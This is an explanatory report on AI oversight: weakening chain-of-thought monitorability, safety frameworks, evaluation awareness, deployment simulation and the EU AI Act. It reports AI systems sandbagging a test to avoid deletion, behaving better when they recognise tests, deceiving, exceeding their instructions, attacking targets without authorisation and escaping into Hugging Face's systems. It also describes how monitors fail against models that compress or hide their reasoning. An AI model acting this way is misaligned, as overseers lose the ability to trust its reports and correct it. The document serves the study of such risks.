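In a few tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. One test added a patient's own opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Across all the tests, however, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra.

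OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could weaken monitoring. One is control over the form of the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower-case letters when told to. The other is solving hard problems without writing any steps. The institute required an immediate answer to problems from mathematics competitions, and expressed their difficulty as the time a strong student would need. A model's "time horizon" is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The system card gives these results:

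| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AI Security Institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written steps (AI Security Institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The institute's later, wider report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), puts Astra's time horizon without written steps at about 40 minutes, against at most about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. The September and December figures differ, but both imply a roughly sevenfold to ninefold increase.

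The figures in minutes are the time a student would need for a competition problem, so they do not show that Astra can silently plan 40 minutes of office work. The institute also warned in September that its estimate might be too high if Astra's training data included some of the problems.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has reported a decline. According to 凤凰网科技, it acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors.

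Readers also have to understand the text they get. The institute could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. The institute tested Astra through the customer interface, which provides summaries of the reasoning. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. If the same happens in ordinary use, a company that rents the model could not rely on the summaries to monitor it.

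### Why the decline may continue

The institute had expected some of this. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, counts more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden internal states will replace those that reason in text, and about whether watching a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm if that happened.

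OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes much of the problem to ordinary improvements in models. Models that predict text more accurately after their initial training can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

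This conclusion is more pessimistic than the one OpenAI reached in 2025, and the Astra results support it. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. If that is right, a developer can follow the best-known advice for keeping reasoning readable and the reasoning can still lose some of its value.

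These results do not show that models routinely hide their reasoning, because the control tests measured what models can do when told to. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Even with explicit instructions, models struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside text about something else. Written reasoning is therefore still good evidence about misbehaviour that takes long and difficult thought. It is now much weaker evidence about anything a model can work out without writing it down, and models can work out more and more this way. An approver who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning about a simple payment learns less from it than they would have a year ago.

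### What the proposed responses would cost

One response is to keep reasoning readable by not training models on how it looks. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid strong pressure of this kind, because a model punished for writing about cheating might stop writing about it and continue to cheat. But developers who avoid such training could lose a possible safety method, process supervision, which rewards good steps as well as good answers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI companies, notes that this method may require training the reasoning itself. Future research might show that process supervision is worth using even if it makes the reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

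An operator could also choose a smaller model and set it to reason at length. OpenAI found in 2025 that such a model could roughly match a larger one set to reason briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". If the smaller model costs a third as much per word but writes five times as many words, the task costs about 1.7 times as much and may take longer. OpenAI measured this trade-off on maths, science and coding, and trained each model only once, so the cost for other work is uncertain. A cheaper option is to ask the model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer and read the reasoning it writes before replying. This improved monitorability in early tests, and an operator needs to pay for it only when an answer looks suspicious.

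Restraint in network design would be harder to secure. Fortune (2026) reported concern about Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before the model writes the next fragment. A model that repeats its L layers k times can carry out about k × L steps without writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. A company that held back alone would lose some efficiency, and its competitors might still build models whose reasoning nobody could read.

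Developers could also report a model's monitorability before each release, and perhaps require it to meet a minimum level. OpenAI has committed to publishing its monitorability test results for new reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. The Astra system card says that OpenAI will not accept further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit, which the card does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

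A limit without a number is easy to move, and a strict limit could delay a profitable model. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its other tests showed that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. Those tests are an uncertain substitute. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples at the two reasoning settings Apollo reported. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Good measurements also take time, and the AI Security Institute could not finish testing Astra's monitorability as an agent before the release.

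Redwood Research has proposed tracking network design as well. Companies would report how many steps in a row their most capable models, including those used only internally, can take without writing anything down, and outsiders would verify the reports. Companies regard their designs as trade secrets, so the proposal suggests that verifiers could interview employees and rely on whistleblower protections instead of inspecting the designs.

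The remaining option, which OpenAI is investigating, is to read the model's activations. Probes can work when a model writes nothing, but each one covers only a single behaviour, and a developer would have to pay for them on top of existing monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that checking all of Astra's tool use for customers already has a "significant compute cost". The AI Security Institute judged in May that newer oversight methods were not yet mature enough to make up for what developers are losing, which is a good reason to spend money on keeping reasoning readable while those methods improve.

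## How developers decide whether to release a model

A developer must decide whether the evidence from probes, audits and written reasoning justifies releasing a model. For years, ethical principles were the main public guidance for these decisions.

### From principles to decisions

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had produced ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of technology at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that such lists would achieve little by themselves. They resembled the principles of medical ethics, but those principles work because doctors also share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long history of professional norms, established ways of applying a principle to a case, and licences they can lose. AI developers had little of this. Two engineers could both endorse fairness and, without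 breaking a rule, build lending models that treat the same applicant differently.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code of ethics changes developers' decisions. They gave 11 workplace dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some participants also received the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and were asked to consider it. Their choices did not differ detectably from those of the other participants. However, the answers had no real consequences, and people may respond differently to a code that their employer enforces.

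*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers responsible for AI ethics. Product launches took priority over their work. Managers judged teams by metrics, and ethical goals were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations cut these workers off from colleagues they relied on, and anyone who raised a concern took a personal risk. A principle is therefore more likely to affect a release if somebody has turned it into a test that the model can fail and given a named person the power to act on the result.

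### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks attempt this for the most severe risks from the most capable, or "frontier", models. In outline, a developer that worries about cyberattacks proceeds as follows:

1. It names the risk, in this case a model that can break into well-defended computer systems.
2. It sets a release threshold, a level of measured capability at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
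3. Testers measure the capability. They give the model good tools and try to remove its habit of refusing, so that a low score reflects inability rather than reluctance.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, and test those too.
5. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a senior executive decides.
6. The company records the decision, the reasons for it and who had the power to stop the release.

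OpenAI followed much of this procedure with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. This is sensible for a severe risk because testers can miss a capability that a determined attacker would later find.

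Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's safeguards included new monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing load. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It released Astra in September.

A release threshold could not have prevented the incident that led to some of these measures, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still being tested. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model can do damage during training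 or internal tests. A framework for such models also needs thresholds for training and internal testing.

The table compares three companies' frameworks. The dates show which version contains each provision.

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, each with required safeguards (2025); the July 2026 version gives a central place to Risk Reports | "High" calls for safeguards before release, and "Critical" for safeguards during development too (April 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels", with tests that should give early warning (September 2025) |
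| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision (April 2025) | Internal governance councils (February 2025) |
| Freedom to amend | The board approves changes after consulting an independent trust (2025) | The company can relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) | The company can revise the framework, and may adopt some safeguards only if others do (February 2025) |

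Anthropic often revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy now begins with the industry-wide recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that were once the core of the policy, have also moved to an appendix.

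In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. GovAI also valued the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model below the threshold in one is not necessarily below it in the other. Laws now require some developers to publish frameworks of this kind, but under all three companies' own rules, the company that wants to sell the model makes the final decision.

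### A small safety case

Developers can use a threshold to determine when they need safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power address that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

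Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its 50,000 invoices a year. The safety case could include the claim that the agent will make, on average, fewer than one unauthorised payment a year.

One supporting argument is that the agent seldom attempts such a payment. In the company's tests on 30,000 invoices, it never did. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 1 in 10,000, which allows up to five attempts a year.

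The other argument is that a monitor stops most attempts. Testers planted 200 unauthorised payments and the monitor blocked 190 of them, or 95%. To be cautious, the company assumes 90%. The expected number of unauthorised payments is then at most

50,000 × 1/10,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5 a year

and the claim holds.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. If it recognises the test invoices and makes ten times as many attempts on real ones, the result rises to 5 a year. If it also hides its attempts better than the testers hid theirs, so that the monitor stops only half, the result is 25. The two safeguards may therefore not be independent, because an agent that can tell a test from real work could defeat both.

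### Models that recognise a test

Recent measurements of evaluation awareness make that assumption hard to defend. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy briefing by O'Brien, describes two ways a model could respond when it recognises a test. It may deliberately score badly on a test of its capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better on a test of its tendencies than it would in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research observed sandbagging in a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and came across a note stating that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

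Models have also become less likely to say when they notice they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An approver who looked for such remarks in the transcripts would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognized a test.

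A model that can recognise tests may misbehave much more often in real work than in testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises 80% of the runs as tests, and always behaves well in those runs. All of the misbehaviour then comes from the other 20%, where the rate is 10%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave at work about 10% of the time, five times the overall test rate.

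This calculation depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which developers do not always report. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

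*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that gave models an opportunity to cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but an effect as large as Fable 5.2's could let a model pass an evaluation it would otherwise fail.

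In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them substantially worse.

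A model that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can look safer than it is when it identifies a test's purpose correctly and more dangerous than it is when it gets the purpose wrong. An approver therefore needs some evidence of how the model behaves in realistic conditions, and cannot account for evaluation awareness by marking every model down by a fixed amount.

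### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tries to provide that evidence before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the basic method:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an older model, and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
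3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The method appears to solve much of the problem of models recognizing tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own conversations came from tests, it answered yes for 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. It answered yes for about 99% or more of the conventional tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

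Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the accuracy of the forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. They defined the error as

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

so that a forecast of twice the true rate and one of half the true rate both score 2. The median error was 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

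The researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at how the released model had behaved, although they had updated their software after its release. They concentrated on behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across the releases they studied, OpenAI also had results from its usual set of difficult prompts for 13 of these changes. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the prompts, which is close to chance.

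The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, and on the researchers' planned statistical test it was no better overall. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple assumption. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. The people who approve releases care most about these larger changes, but they do not know in advance which behaviours will change.

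The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software, which they have since corrected. They estimate that under perfectly matched conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Auditing simulated conversations looks more promising for this behaviour, since in retrospect an audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

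OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such disasters daily. Developers still have to look for these failures with hostile tests, which models more easily recognise as tests.

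The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Users seldom ask a model to run a department for a week if they know it can't, so their old conversations contain few such requests. Reliable grading also depends partly on readable reasoning, which is harder to obtain from OpenAI's newer models.

Long tasks are also difficult to simulate, because an unreleased agent cannot safely be allowed to delete real files or send real emails. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the original code and a database of past tool responses. They used about 120,000 records of work by agents inside OpenAI. A judge model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulation for the real thing 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after the improvements, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

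That result shows that the imitation is convincing, but not that it can predict what an agent will do over several days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited use by the company's own staff revealed failures in a long-running model that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. For an agent that works for days, a small, closely watched internal trial may be the best test a developer has, provided the agent cannot reach anything valuable.

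### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

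Those two faults are worse together. In the invoice example, an agent that exceeds its authority makes more unauthorised payments, and if it also misreports its actions, those payments are harder to catch. A developer could tolerate some of either fault if the other were rare, but GPT-6.1 had become worse on both.

The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release close to the launch date, even at a company with strong reasons to go ahead. GPT-6.1 failed on its tendencies, so the rule that stopped it was apparently not one of the published capability thresholds. OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the internal use of models like Astra, and it had promised a very high standard of alignment for models with advanced cyber capabilities. But without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far below the standard a model fell, or whether the next model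 passes because it improved or because OpenAI lowered the standard.

A comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard if that model had serious faults. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the AI Security Institute published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on the day of the announcement. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive software developers, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

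Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the tests on GPT-6.1, because the company never released it. Hsu and Arnesen's research raises the possibility that the tests made the model look more dangerous than it would have been in use. The tests might equally have missed something worse. Jackson considers the theory that OpenAI staged the cancellation for publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, so a staged cancellation was unlikely to impress them.

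OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model and work on the faults. Outsiders would then have to trust that the repairs also hold in situations unlike the tests. Even Transluce, an outside assessor due to start work at OpenAI in December, could not have published its findings on a model like this. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the agreement bars it from publishing results on internal-only models.

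### Whether competition erodes the rules

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it. The best model on the market attracts the most customers, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies that are behind have even more to gain from ignoring a safety concern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both allowed for this pressure in their frameworks by reserving the right to do less if rivals do less. Each company can then cite another's weaker rules as its reason for relaxing its own. GovAI similarly worries that other developers might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

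Pressure can also affect the people who apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. The company disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whoever is right, it is a poor sign that outsiders had only conflicting reports to tell them whether a central part of the procedure still existed. Some outside testers told Axios that companies now give them days rather than weeks to study a model before release.

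OpenAI's decisions in 2026 suggest that competition does not always override safety rules. Between July and September, the company paused its staff's access to one model, slowed the release of a second and cancelled a third, even though it had a great deal to lose. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings, and that Anthropic was insisting its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

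These cases probably make the rules look stronger than they are. Outsiders tend to hear about the models a company stops, and much less about those that barely passed or concerns that managers dismissed. The August pause also followed a break-in that had already embarrassed OpenAI, so the company might have slowed down even without a framework. All three delays come from one developer within three months, which is too little evidence to predict what a company would do if it had to wait a year while a rival sold a better model.

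The timing of OpenAI's rewrite is another reason for caution. The company announced it was replacing the Preparedness Framework in the same month that Astra approached the framework's highest cyber threshold. Its explanation is reasonable, since most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company builds. But a threshold offers little assurance if the company can change it when a model is about to cross it. A developer could remove much of that doubt by publishing the pass mark before it tests a model and keeping the existing rules until it has decided whether to release that model. If it then made an exception, it could report who approved the exception and why.

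## What the law requires

A developer can't rewrite the law whenever it wants, as it can its own release rules. The most detailed law on AI is the EU AI Act. It bans nine practices by the European Commission's count, including social scoring, and places few or no duties on most other systems. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or assessing borrowers, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whatever people use them for.

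### A credit-scoring system under the AI Act

If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to banks, the EU AI Act treats the company as the provider and each bank as a deployer. An American company would have the same duties as a European one, because the Act also covers foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

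The company must start with risk management. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, take account of data from actual use, and reduce the risks until it judges the remainder acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act gives no figures, so the company chooses its own. It might decide that predicted default rates must be within two percentage points of actual ones for every age group, and it could not then relax that standard after a bad result.

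The company must also write technical documentation covering the system's design, data and test results, and keep it for ten years. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside body to check compliance, so a credit-scoring company checks its own. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these last three steps.

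The system must record events automatically throughout its life. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* says the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and deployers for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Credit scoring surely calls for longer, since few borrowers default within six months, and a bank that deleted its logs at that point could not investigate later defaults.

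Logs can also miss people's part in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A bank's log might show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, but not whether the officer had read the file.

The company must give the banks instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and how to interpret its scores. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

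Awareness is a weak safeguard, since even the best-performing group of reviewers in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply all the required controls and still have overseers who rarely use them well. A regulator could reasonably read "effectively" as requiring evidence, such as the results of a trial in which loan officers reviewed files with planted errors.

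After the sale, the company has to keep checking that the system complies. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to have a monitoring plan and actively collect performance data throughout the system's life, including, where relevant, data on how the system interacts with other AI systems. The company depends on its customers for much of this data. It knows each applicant's score, but only the bank knows who repaid, so the company would have little to monitor unless the contract required the bank to share repayment data.

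The company must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days, or ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

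These deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. That works for an obvious failure such as a collapsed power grid. In credit scoring, however, the most likely serious incident is discrimination, which may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. If a company monitors its system badly, years could pass before the deadline starts to run. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that authorities may find it hard to apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly.

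### What the banks must do

Each bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The bank must monitor the system and, if it presents a serious risk, suspend its use and tell the provider. The bank must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, a duty quoted by Blue Note Logic, a compliance-software company. Applicants may also have the right to an explanation under Article 86. Before using such systems at work, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

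Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A bank would have to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
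- who will oversee it
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The bank must send the results to the authorities and update them when circumstances change. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

A provider tests a system for all its customers, so a system that is accurate across the EU might still do badly for a bank whose applicants are mostly seasonal workers. The assessment is the best opportunity under the Act to catch this before anyone is refused a loan, provided the bank examines its own data rather than repeating the provider's claims.

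### The delay and the missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines*. The requirements for listed uses, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

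Missing technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but does not say how to measure it for a credit score. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the methods. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard receives a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it meets the corresponding requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

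The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Marcelin (2026) reports in the European Parliament briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that the bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Without standards, two companies could measure accuracy in incompatible ways and both claim to comply. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

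The new timetable is still tight. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to apply it. The guidance will include a template, which will be voluntary because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding format.

Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the preamble reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this exemption to later copies. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a medical device before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption helps makers of AI agents much less because they replace the underlying models every few months, although lawyers are likely to dispute which replacements are significant.

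### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is

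operations ≈ 6 × weights × fragments of training text

so a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and passes the threshold. Its provider must evaluate the model, including with hostile tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. This reporting duty is separate from the one for high-risk systems, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* points out.

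A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Its safety chapter calls for developers to adopt a framework much like the company frameworks already described, with risk levels set in advance and, in most cases, outside evaluators. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

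Signing an approved code does not guarantee that a provider complies with the law. The provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested one for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models therefore have less legal certainty than a company that sells credit scores will have once the standards that apply to it are ready.

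### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test came from the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered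 insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews, reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

In November the Commission asked for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

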